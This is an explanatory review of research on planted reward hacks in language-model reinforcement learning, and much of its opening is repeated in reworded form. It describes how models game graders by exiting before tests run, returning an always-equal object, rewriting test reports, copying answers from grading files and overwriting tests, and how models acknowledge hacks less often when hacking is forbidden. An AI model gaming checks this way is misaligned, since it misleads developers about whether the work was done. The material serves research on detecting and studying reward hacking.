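# How Easy a Planted Reward Hack Is to Find, and Whether the Hack Rate Should Count as the Dose

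## What is a planted reward hack, and what does it mean to make one easier to find?

Reward hacking means getting a high score from an automatic grader without doing the task as intended. It is a side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Developers give a language model a task, such as a programming problem, and the model makes one complete attempt, called a rollout. A program called the grader scores the rollout, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make rollouts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many current algorithms have the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. Nobody has to read the attempts, so training can use huge numbers of them, but the model learns whatever earns a high score, even if the developers would have rejected it had they looked.

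Definitions of reward hacking differ slightly in wording. NIST, the US standards agency, describes models that converge on unintended solutions because those solutions earn a high reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as an action that scores well but that the developers or users did not intend. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition for arithmetic puzzles, where a rollout is a hack if the test file reports a pass (a proxy reward of 1) but the answer does not solve the puzzle (a true reward of 0). Training uses only the proxy reward.

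A model can get full marks on a coding task without doing it. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts dates. The grader saves the model's code to a file, runs a set of tests on it and reads the exit code, a number that every program returns to the operating system when it stops. By convention, zero means that nothing went wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, prints a teaching version of such a grader, whose last line gives a reward of 1.0 if the exit code is zero and 0.0 otherwise. Now suppose the submission sorts nothing and instead forces the whole process to stop immediately with exit code zero. The grader gives it full marks even though none of the tests ran.

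This trick, usually written `sys.exit(0)`, is one of three that Golechha, Black and Bloom deliberately left open in their training tasks at the UK AI Security Institute for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The second returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. The third adds a configuration file that changes failed tests to passed ones in the report. All three are easy to block. For example, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) uses a second, stricter grader for auditing. This grader calls the function directly and compares its output with the expected text, so a program that quits early fails because it returns nothing.

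### Why researchers plant exploits

Some loopholes occur by accident. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models working on software repairs searched the project's Git history, the record of all past changes, found the real fix there and copied it. The developers deleted the history, which is sensible in production. Accidental loopholes are awkward for research because nobody knows beforehand how many a task contains. Researchers therefore can't tell how many a model passed up, and they have to search transcripts for the ones it used.

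A planted exploit is a loophole that experimenters put into a task on purpose and whose use they can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) plants files around text games and automatically flags any use of them. One reason to plant exploits is to measure how inclined a model is to hack. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) gave seven AI agents three small prediction problems in which a flaw in the data offered a shortcut to a better public score. The agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs, although an honest method would also have made progress on two of the problems. A low rate on such a test would be weaker evidence than a high one. As *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) notes about its own benchmark, a low rate means only that the agent did not take the opportunities the researchers had planted.

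The other reason is to produce models that hack, so that researchers can see what hacking does to them. The main worry is emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour on unrelated tasks that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises the original finding, in which models trained on insecure code went on to give malicious advice and to assert that humans should be enslaved. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack the company's own coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce that result with openly available models, which hacked fairly reliably but showed misalignment only in some runs and on some tests.

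In experiments of this second kind, many models never find the exploit, so experimenters make it easier to find. They may describe it in the prompt, or use synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on invented articles until it knows some fact, here that certain hacks exist. Golechha and colleagues generated about 70,000 such documents, including fake news stories, research papers and blog posts. Others give the model more access than it would normally have. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model can overwrite the grader, and acknowledges that production systems do not usually allow this. All of these set-ups are somewhat artificial, and they make the exploit easier to find in quite different ways.

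### The hack rate as a product

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a hack by OpenAI's o3. The model was asked to search a 50-megabyte log and write down the entries that matched certain conditions, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. Instead, it listed the files in the task folder, saw a file of grading data that the instructions never mentioned, and copied the answers from it in two steps. The grader marked the result correct. For this to happen, the exploit had to exist, the model had to notice it, try it and succeed, and the grader had to reward the result. A hack can fail at any of these points.

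Given that the exploit exists, the share of rollouts that end in a successful hack is

hack rate = P(notice) × P(try given notice) × P(succeed given try).

"Notice" has to mean that the model understands that the file is a way to score and roughly how to use it, not just that the file is on the screen. The formula is then the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, and it holds as long as the model never hacks by accident. Accidental hacks do occasionally happen. Roth and colleagues warn that a weak model may set off a planted bug without meaning to, and that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. Reward comes after success and does not appear in the formula, but it matters a great deal in training. Each rewarded hack makes the next one more likely, so the three probabilities change as training goes on.

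Two settings can produce the same hack rate for different reasons. In one hypothetical task, the exploit is in an obscure folder. Half the rollouts notice it, 40% of those try it, and 90% of the tries work, so the hack rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18%. In another hypothetical task, the prompt describes the exploit and asks the model not to use it. 90% of the rollouts notice it, only 20% of those try it, and every try works, so the hack rate is 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.0 = 18%.

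| Out of 1,000 rollouts | Buried exploit | Announced exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Never notices | 500 | 100 |
| Notices, does not try | 300 | 720 |
| Tries and fails | 20 | 0 |
| Tries and succeeds | 180 | 180 |

An experimenter who looked only at the bottom row would call the two exploits the same, since both have a hack rate of 0.18. But if both were made impossible to miss and nothing else changed, the buried exploit's hack rate would double to 0.36, while the announced exploit's would rise only to 0.20.

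Real models do show this gap between noticing a hack and trying it. *Why do models task game* follows one rollout in which DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard draw itself in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. The automatic check on the dashboard's appearance was out of service. At step 27 the model remarked that nothing enforced the appearance requirement, but decided to respect it anyway. It did the same at step 63. At step 112, after throwing away all its work and starting again, it settled on a version that took 143 milliseconds and matched the original output only 7.7% of the time. It had known about the loophole for 85 steps before using it. The behaviour occurred in only 2 of 77 rollouts, so this example is not typical.

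A model can also know about a hack without being disposed to use it. After synthetic document finetuning, Golechha and colleagues' models mentioned the specific hacks in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the original models. Yet before reinforcement learning, and without hints in the prompt, the finetuned models almost never used the hacks. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, saw something similar in *Investigating reward hacking*. After training on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of a fresh set when told to look for them. This is the elicited hack rate, the share of attempts in which a model finds and uses the exploit on request. Without the request, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

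Less willingness to use exploits, rather than less ability, probably explains most of the difference between Qwen and the other model. But telling a model to look for exploits makes it search harder as well as giving it permission to use them, so Qwen may also have noticed fewer exploits when it wasn't told to look.

Very low hack rates are the hardest to interpret. *SysAdmin* (2026) found no gaming by Grok-4 Fast Reasoning in 400 tasks because the model gave up before it reached the opportunities. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the model would have done if it had reached them. Phan and colleagues record separately whether an agent found the planted clue. They could therefore show that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer clues than three newer agents on matched tasks and also acted on fewer of the ones they found.

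### Discoverability, and three things that move with it

Discoverability is how likely a given model is to notice a planted exploit and work out how to use it. Making an exploit easier to find should therefore mean raising only P(notice), but most changes an experimenter can make also affect permission, incentive or execution.

Permission is whether the model has reason to think that the hack is allowed. It acts mainly on P(try given notice). Prasad and colleagues tested it by adding a rule against invalid shortcuts to half of their runs, and the average hack rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the fall came from GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 points more often with the rule than without it. The rule may have worked partly as a hint, because it warned against data leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities, which were the shortcuts in question. I don't expect this effect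 to be large, since most of the agents showed in their transcripts that they had recognised the problem when they cheated, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

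## What is a planted reward hack, and what does it mean to make one easier to find?

Reward hacking means getting a high score from an automatic grader without doing the task as intended. It is a side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Developers give a language model a task, such as a programming problem, and let it make one complete attempt, called a rollout. A program called the grader scores the rollout, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make rollouts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many current algorithms have the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. Nobody has to read the attempts, so training can use huge numbers of them. But the model learns whatever earns a high score, even if the developers would have rejected it had they looked.

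Definitions of reward hacking differ a little in wording. NIST, the US standards agency, describes models that converge on unintended solutions because those solutions earn a high reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action if it scores well and the developers or users did not intend it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition for arithmetic puzzles. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports a pass, and the true reward is 1 if the answer really solves the puzzle. A rollout is a hack when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. The model never receives the true reward during training.

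A model can earn full marks on a coding task without doing what was asked. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts dates. The grader saves the model's code to a file, runs a set of tests on it and reads the exit code, a number that every program returns to the operating system when it stops. Zero conventionally means no error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, prints a teaching version of such a grader, whose last line awards 1.0 if the exit code is zero and 0.0 otherwise. If the submitted code sorts nothing and instead forces the whole process to stop immediately with exit code zero, the grader awards full marks even though no tests ran.

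Golechha, Black and Bloom deliberately left this trick (in Python, `sys.exit(0)`) and two others open in their training tasks at the UK AI Security Institute, as they describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The second trick is to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. The third is to add a configuration file that changes failed tests to passed ones in the report. A stricter grader can block all three. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) keep a stricter grader for auditing. It calls the function directly and compares its output with the expected text, so a program that quits early fails because it returns nothing.

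### Why researchers plant exploits

Tasks can contain loopholes that nobody planted. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models working on software repairs searched the project's Git history, the record of past changes, found the real fix there and copied it. The developers deleted the history that exposed the fixes, which makes sense when the aim is a better model. Accidental loopholes are awkward for research on hacking because nobody knows beforehand how many a task contains. Researchers therefore can't tell how many chances a model passed up, and they have to search transcripts to find the ones it took.

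A planted exploit is a loophole that the experimenter put into a task on purpose and can recognise when a model uses it. For example, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant files around text games and automatically flag any use of them. One reason to plant exploits is to measure how inclined a model is to hack. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven AI agents three small prediction problems, each with a shortcut to a better public score. An honest method would also have made progress on two of the three. The agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. A low rate on such a test would be weaker evidence than a high one. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that a low rate on their own benchmark, *CheatBench*, would mean only that the agent did not take the planted opportunities.

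The other reason is to produce models that hack, so that researchers can study how hacking affects them. The main worry is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour on unrelated tasks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises the original finding, in which models trained on insecure code went on to give malicious advice and assert that humans should be enslaved. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce a later Anthropic result, in which models that learned to hack the company's own coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Using openly available models, they got hacking fairly reliably but misalignment only in some runs and on some tests.

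In experiments of this kind, many models never find the exploit, so the experimenters help. They may describe it in the prompt, or they may use synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on invented articles until it knows some fact, here that certain hacks exist. Golechha and colleagues generated about 70,000 such documents in the style of news stories, research papers and blog posts. Others make the exploit easy to reach. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model can overwrite the grader itself, and concedes that production systems don't typically work this way.

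### The hack rate as a product

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes an episode in which OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log and write down the entries that matched certain conditions, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. The model listed the contents of the task folder, saw a file of grading data that the instructions never mentioned, and copied the answers from it in two steps. The grader marked the result correct. A hack like this happens only if an exploit exists, the model notices it, tries it and succeeds, and the grader rewards the result.

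Given that the exploit exists, the share of rollouts that end in a successful hack is

hack rate = P(notice) × P(try given notice) × P(succeed given try).

A model "notices" the file only if it sees it and understands that it is a way to score, and roughly how to use it. With that definition, the formula is the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, and it holds as long as no model hacks by accident. Roth and colleagues warn that a weak model may do so by triggering a planted bug unintentionally. Reward comes after success and does not appear in the formula, but each rewarded hack makes the next one more likely, so the three probabilities change during training.

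Two settings can produce the same hack rate for different reasons. In a hypothetical task where the exploit sits in an obscure folder, half the rollouts might notice it, 40% of those try it, and 90% of the tries work, for a hack rate of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18%. In another, where the prompt describes the exploit and asks the model not to use it, 90% might notice it, 20% of those try it, and every try works, which also gives 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.0 = 18%.

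| Out of 1,000 rollouts | Buried exploit | Announced exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Never notices | 500 | 100 |
| Notices, does not try | 300 | 720 |
| Tries and fails | 20 | 0 |
| Tries and succeeds | 180 | 180 |

The bottom row alone doesn't show how differently the two exploits would respond to being made impossible to miss. With nothing else changed, the buried exploit's hack rate would double from 0.18 to 0.36, while the announced exploit's would rise only from 0.18 to 0.20.

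Real models do show a gap between noticing a loophole and trying to exploit it. *Why do models task game* describes one rollout in which DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard render in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. The automatic check on the dashboard's appearance wasn't working. The model remarked on this at step 27 but decided to keep the appearance intact, and it did the same at step 63. At step 112, 85 steps after first mentioning the broken check, the model had thrown away all its work and started again, and it settled on a version that took 143 milliseconds but whose output was only a 7.7% match with the original. This behaviour was rare (2 of 77 rollouts), so the example is an illustration, not a typical case.

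Finetuning can also give a model knowledge of a hack without making it likely to use it. After synthetic document finetuning, Golechha and colleagues' models mentioned the specific hacks in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But before reinforcement learning, and without hints in the prompt, the finetuned models almost never used the hacks.

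EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran a more direct comparison in *Investigating reward hacking*. After training on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were told to look for exploits in a fresh set, and each found and used them in about 35% of attempts. This share is called the elicited hack rate. Without the instruction, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The gap is probably mostly because Qwen was less willing to hack. But telling a model to look for exploits makes it search harder as well as giving it permission to use them, so Qwen may also have noticed fewer exploits without the instruction.

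Very low hack rates are the hardest to interpret. *SysAdmin* (2026) found no gaming by Grok-4 Fast Reasoning in 400 tasks because the model gave up too early, so the result is little evidence of what it would have done had it kept going. Phan and colleagues record separately whether an agent found the planted clue, so they could be more specific about GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These older models found fewer clues than three newer agents did on matched tasks, and also acted on fewer of the ones they found.

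### Discoverability, and three things that move with it

Discoverability is how likely a given model is to notice a planted exploit and work out how to use it. Making an exploit easier to find should therefore mean raising that probability, P(notice), without changing permission, incentive or execution. In practice, many of the changes an experimenter can make also affect at least one of those three.

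Permission is whether the model has reason to think the hack is allowed. It mainly affects P(try given notice). Prasad and colleagues tested it by adding a rule against invalid shortcuts to half of their runs, and the average hack rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the fall came from one model, GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 points more often with the rule than without it. The rule may have worked partly as a hint, because it named some of the shortcuts being tested: data leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities. This effect was probably small, since most of the agents showed that they recognised the problem when they cheated, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

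Incentive is what a model gains by hacking compared with working honestly. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model could see a hint about how the environment would grade it. It exploited the hint when the label was "reward", and increasingly over training when the label was "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss", even though the hint was equally visible in every case. Harder tasks also change the incentive, because honest attempts then seldom earn reward. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking once they switched to harder programming problems. *The Troy Moment* (2026) takes the cleaner approach of keeping an impossible task fixed while varying the threatened punishment, the claimed authority, the wording and the actions available.

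Execution means carrying the hack out once the model knows what to do, and its difficulty affects P(succeed given try). The 26 kinds of exploit in EleutherAI's collection range from inserting a particular string as a comment, which takes no skill, to altering the inputs from which the grader computes the expected answers. A small model could read the code, notice the second kind of exploit and still fail to carry it out. An experimenter who makes a hack "harder" can easily confuse discoverability with execution. For example, the top difficulty level that Roth and colleagues use encrypts the planted answer file, which gives the model more to find and more to do. They also report that agents sometimes triggered a planted bug but failed to turn it into a win.

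How easy an exploit is to find matters in experiments that vary reward hacking to see how it affects a model. Suppose a researcher trains copies of a model under four conditions (no exploit, an exploit alone, an exploit with a hint, and an exploit with a full description), then tests each copy for emergent misalignment. The nominal setting is what the researcher fixed in advance, namely whether the exploit exists and the level of hint, access or concealment. The realized hack rate is the measured share of attempts in which the model used the exploit. Either could serve as the dose, the quantity of the supposed cause that the researcher plots the outcome against.

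An experiment that varies reward hacking to see what it does to a model could count either the nominal setting or the realized hack rate as the dose, and the two can differ widely. When Golechha and colleagues gave four models the same synthetic documents and the same exploitable tasks, both Olmo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models did not. By nominal setting, all four received the same dose. The realized rate separates them, but the researchers did not assign it, and whatever made the Olmo models readier to hack might also have made them readier to misbehave elsewhere. Similarly, patients who skip their pills in a drug trial may differ in health from those who take them. Using the realized rate would also assign the same dose, 0.18, to the buried exploit and the announced one.

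## How do hints and prior knowledge change whether a model finds the exploit?

The most direct way to make an exploit easier to find is to tell the model about it. The strongest hint is working code for the hack in the prompt, which the model only has to copy. If the prompt describes the hack in plain English, the model has to write the code itself, and if the hint is subtle, the model first has to work out that there is a hack. Knowledge from earlier training usually helps less than any of these, because nothing in the prompt points to it. With no information, the model has to come across the hack by itself. Less information generally makes hacking slower and less reliable, but there are exceptions. In one experiment, a plain English description worked better than code, and one model that failed to learn hacking from implanted knowledge learned it in a different setting with no information.

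A little information can matter a lot because reinforcement learning only strengthens behaviour that the model already produces sometimes. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and hacks with probability p on each. The chance that at least one attempt is a hack is 1 − (1 − p)^16. If p is 0.001, this chance is 1.6%. If a hint raises p to 0.1, it is 81%. Hu and colleagues used 16 attempts when the prompt described the hacks, and 32 when the model had only implanted knowledge. Golechha and colleagues also had to increase the number of attempts for models without hints.

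### Hints in the prompt

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used the system prompt to tell Llama-3.3-70B that some training environments are vulnerable to hacks, and named two: exiting before the tests run and hardcoding the expected outputs. For each hack, the prompt included a sample request and a reply containing the finished code. The 103 programming problems had deliberately wrong tests, so a correct solution would fail. Training lasted only 24 steps, and the runs that learned to hack were hacking in nearly every rollout by the end.

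The UK AI Security Institute's study, which Golechha and colleagues published in March 2026, compared several styles of hint. It used Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks came from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. The team removed easier problems until Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5% of the rest. A rollout earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting its reasoning in the right format. The three planted hacks were the early exit, the object that equals everything and the configuration file that rewrites the test report. In the main runs with hints, the system prompt described all three and asked the model not to use them.

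The Institute also varied the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point during training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With the penalty, training maximises roughly

average reward − β × KL(trained model, original model).

The KL term is the average, over the trained model's rollouts, of the logarithm of each rollout's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original. The penalty is this term multiplied by β. If the original model hacked in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, and the trained model hacks in all of them but otherwise writes the same kinds of hack, the KL term is ln 1000, or about 6.9. At β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.14 points, compared with a reward of 4 points for passing the tests. The comparison is rough, because the training algorithm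 rescales rewards, but it suggests that a penalty of this size would slow hacking down without cancelling the reward for it.

With hints in the prompt, each of the four models learned to hack with at least two of the three values of β that the Institute tried (0, 0.005 and 0.02), although one run of the larger Olmo learned to hack and then stopped. The models learned faster at lower values. A hint also makes the KL penalty smaller, because training code normally computes the trained and original models' probabilities with the same prompt, including the hint. If the hint alone would make the original model hack in 1 of 10 rollouts, the KL term in the example falls from 6.9 to 2.3.

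For the larger Olmo, the team ran a sweep that combined hint styles, including full code, detailed English and subtle hints, with four values of β up to 0.1. Detailed English led to hacking most consistently, which is surprising because code leaves the model less to do. Golechha and colleagues worried that a model might copy code from the prompt and learn nothing more general, but that would explain why hacking caused less misalignment, rather than why there was less hacking. Perhaps a description is easier to adapt to a new problem than a finished example is. The result could also be luck, since the sweep covered only one model and a run's first few hacks depend partly on chance. Jose and Stastny's runs show that code in the prompt can work very well, so the Institute's ranking may not hold for other models. It is safer to conclude only that a model can learn to hack without being shown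 the code.

EleutherAI tried much weaker hints. Its dataset contains about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. A secure grader scores the same submissions, so a gap between the two scores suggests hacking. Every problem description includes a hint from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit, but EleutherAI disguised the hints as plausible specifications, logs or error messages.

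These hints were not enough for Qwen 3. EleutherAI trained mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions, and tried single attempts, second attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run EleutherAI shows, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' results grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that gap came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed the flawed graders' weak tests, so it overstates the hacking. EleutherAI decided against telling the models to look for hacks because developers would be unlikely to do so when training a real coding model.

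It's unclear whether the Qwen models missed the hints or noticed them but didn't use them. In EleutherAI's finetuning experiment, Qwen 3 32B could find exploits on request but seldom used them otherwise, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. But that model was larger and had already seen examples of exploits, so the smaller ones may well have missed the hints too. A hint can also be easy to notice but take work to use. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), the hack was learned more slowly when the hint gave the answer to a maths problem as a sum to work out, though the final reward was about the same.

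### Knowledge from earlier training

Synthetic document finetuning teaches the model the information beforehand, so the prompt doesn't have to mention it. The Institute trained each of its four models for two passes over its roughly 70,000 documents, about 150 million tokens (word fragments) in total. It then used ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, followed by reinforcement learning on the same CodeContests tasks without hints.

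The documents taught the models about the hacks, but before reinforcement learning the models almost never used the hacks without hints. The original models never hacked in the same tests. A difference that small is hard to measure, but it could still matter because training needs only an occasional hack to reinforce.

The Institute ran the reinforcement learning twice for each document-trained model without hints in the prompt. Both times, the Olmo models learned to hack and the GPT-OSS models didn't. The GPT-OSS models were capable of the hacks, since they had learned them when the prompt described them. Because of a configuration mistake, the team also trained the document-trained models with the hints in the prompt, and all four learned to hack. Adding the hints therefore changed the outcome for GPT-OSS.

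One possible reason is when the models read the documents. Olmo read them before any instruction tuning, whereas GPT-OSS read them after OpenAI had finished its own training. Knowledge added at the end may have less influence on what a model does, but the experiment can't separate this explanation from other differences between the two families. Tests before reinforcement learning also didn't predict the outcome. When the prompt described the hacks, the documents made GPT-OSS more likely to hack but generally had no such effect on Olmo.

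Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three hacks, about 49,000 documents and four other models. All four learned to hack without any mention of hacking in the prompt, although Qwen2.5-Coder-7B began later and hacked less often. As controls, they also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B with only the documents and with only reinforcement learning. In both conditions the models rarely passed even the exploitable grader, so they can't have hacked successfully very often. In this set-up, at least, the models needed both the documents and reinforcement learning to hack often.

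A prompt that never mentions hacking can still contain a hint. Hu and colleagues told their trained agents in the system prompt that, before running the tests, the testing tool would automatically load any extra files the agents created. Most models would probably read this as a routine technical detail, but for a model that has read many articles about hacking tests with a configuration file, it is close to instructions for the hack.

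Earlier training can also include examples of hacking, and very few are needed. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues give a model some numbers and a target, and ask for an expression that uses each number once to reach the target. The model returns one file with its answer and another with the test, and it can cheat by editing the test. To prepare models for this task, they collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. Sometimes o4-mini couldn't find an answer and rewrote the test so that it always passed. They kept every solution that passed, as is common practice, which left 15,599 examples. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

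Those few examples had a large effect on some models. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not hacked, finetuned them on o4-mini's solutions, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to hack within 100 steps and ended with hack rates above 96%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

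Finetuning changes a model in many ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the cheating examples were responsible, but a further run comes close. The researchers removed them all, finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining examples and ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles without cheating.

They also varied the share of cheats while holding the finetuning set at 2,000 examples, using three smaller models.

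| Model | Final hack rate with 5% cheats | Final hack rate with 10% or 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |

All three models began to hack later when 5% of the examples were cheats than when the share was higher. For Llama, the share of cheats affected only how soon hacking began, while for the two Qwen models it also affected the rate at which hacking levelled off. An experimenter who measured only Llama's final hack rate would conclude that the share of cheats didn't matter.

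The examples also influenced which hack the models used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini rewrite the test, cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that learned to hack without any examples, instead changed the target number to one it could reach. Prior knowledge can therefore lead a model to use one exploit when another is equally available, so a detector that recognises only some exploits may miss the one the model uses.

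### No information

Models can also learn to hack without any help. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of exploitable coding tasks, without documents about hacking or hints in the prompt. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily. They went on to overwrite tests, read out the expected answers and replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

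GPT-OSS 120b is the same model that had failed to learn hacking in the Institute's experiment, despite reading about the exact hacks it needed. The results probably differ because of the tasks and how the researchers presented them. Yudelson and Ivanov used a curriculum, choosing and ordering tasks to encourage the model to explore and changing the mixture as it mastered some of them. Their tasks also offered dozens of possible hacks instead of three, which gave the model a better chance of trying one by accident or after failing to solve a task legitimately.

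"No information" also means only that the experimenter provides none. A model trained on a large part of the internet's code has already learned what an exit code is and how test files work, and its training data may well have included discussions of cheating on tests. But it lacks a reason to connect that knowledge with the task.

Other attempts without hints have had mixed results. Kimi initially hacked less readily than GPT-OSS, and never found the hacks in one set of software repair tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov say that Anthropic reportedly struggled to get Claude to find hacks without documents or prompting. *Steering RL Training* describes a set-up designed to need neither. The loophole lets the model overwrite the tests, and hacking appeared after training. Hints were left out to make the set-up realistic, since models outside the laboratory often hack without encouragement.

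### Information and permission

The main weakness of using hints to control discoverability is that a hint can also permit, forbid or request the hack it describes. Even a prohibition can increase hacking. In an invented example where every try works, a model without a hint notices the exploit in 0.1% of rollouts and tries it in half of those, so its hack rate is 0.05%. If the prompt describes the exploit and forbids it, the model always notices it but tries it in only 1% of rollouts. The hack rate is then 1%, which gives reinforcement learning 20 times as many hacks to reward. The Institute's main hints described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, and all four models learned to hack.

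The Institute tested the effect of permission more directly by training the smaller Olmo six times, each time with a different ending to the system prompt, taken from Anthropic's earlier study. Hu and colleagues used five of the six endings and printed their wording.

| Variant | What the prompt adds to its description of the hacks |
|---|---|
| `please_hack` | Asks the model to hack whenever it can, because this helps to test the environments, and calls hacking aligned behaviour in this case |
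| `hacking_okay` | Says that the only goal is to pass the grading script, with the task description merely a guide |
| `neutral` | Makes no judgement, and presents the hacks as things that models have done in training |
| `dont_hack` | Calls the hacks undesirable and tells the model to solve problems normally |
| `hacking_is_misaligned` | Calls the hacks undesirable and says that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them |
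| `none` | Nothing |

The model learned to hack under all six prompts, fastest when the prompt encouraged hacking and slowest when the prompt discouraged it. The prompts gave essentially the same information about the hacks, so the differences in speed probably came from whether the prompt permitted hacking. However, one run per prompt on a single model isn't enough to establish the size of the effect.

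Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern in four other models over 500 training steps. By the end, almost every submission that passed the tests was a hack, whichever ending the prompt had. The two discouraging endings delayed hacking and reduced it modestly. Yudelson and Ivanov added a much harsher prohibition halfway through training, after the model had learned to hack. The hack rate dropped for a while, then recovered.

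A prohibition tends to wear off because the grader doesn't enforce it. Whenever the model disobeys and passes the tests, training rewards the disobedience along with the hack. But if the model almost always obeys, training has little disobedience to reward, and the prohibition may last. This may have happened in Countdown-Code, where Khalifa and colleagues told a model already primed to cheat not to modify the test file. Hacking stayed below 20%, but the model solved only about 40% of the puzzles with the milder wording and ended up solving none with the stricter wording.

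Permission also affects how easy the hacking is to see. Hu and colleagues had another model read the reasoning that accompanied each hack. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B openly acknowledged the hack in 98% of cases when the prompt requested hacking, but in only 0.7% when the prompt forbade it. Counting hacks by reading the model's reasoning would therefore show a large difference between the two prompts, mostly because the model acknowledged its hacks less often when hacking was forbidden.

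Synthetic documents have the same problem, because an article about a hack usually takes some attitude towards it. Jose and Stastny created roughly 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Llama-3.3-70B then learned to hack faster and more reliably than it had without them, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 steps. Jose and Stastny credit both the knowledge and the positive attitude. The attitude probably did more, because they describe using the same reinforcement learning with and without the documents, and its prompt already contained code for the hacks, so the model had little left to learn from the documents.

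But disapproval in the documents doesn't necessarily prevent hacking. Hu and colleagues' documents repeatedly called the hacks misaligned, and all four of their models learned to hack anyway. A direct comparison would need two sets of documents that give the same facts with opposite attitudes toward the hacks, followed by identical training.

Khalifa and colleagues showed that hacking can depend strongly on a single hint. During reinforcement learning, they added a short passage to the prompt describing a loophole in the environment and how to override the test so that it would pass. This is a form of inoculation prompting, in which developers mention or excuse a bad behaviour in the training prompt so that the model is less likely to show it later without that text. With the passage, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly 100% of rollouts. When the researchers removed it after training,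 hacking almost disappeared.

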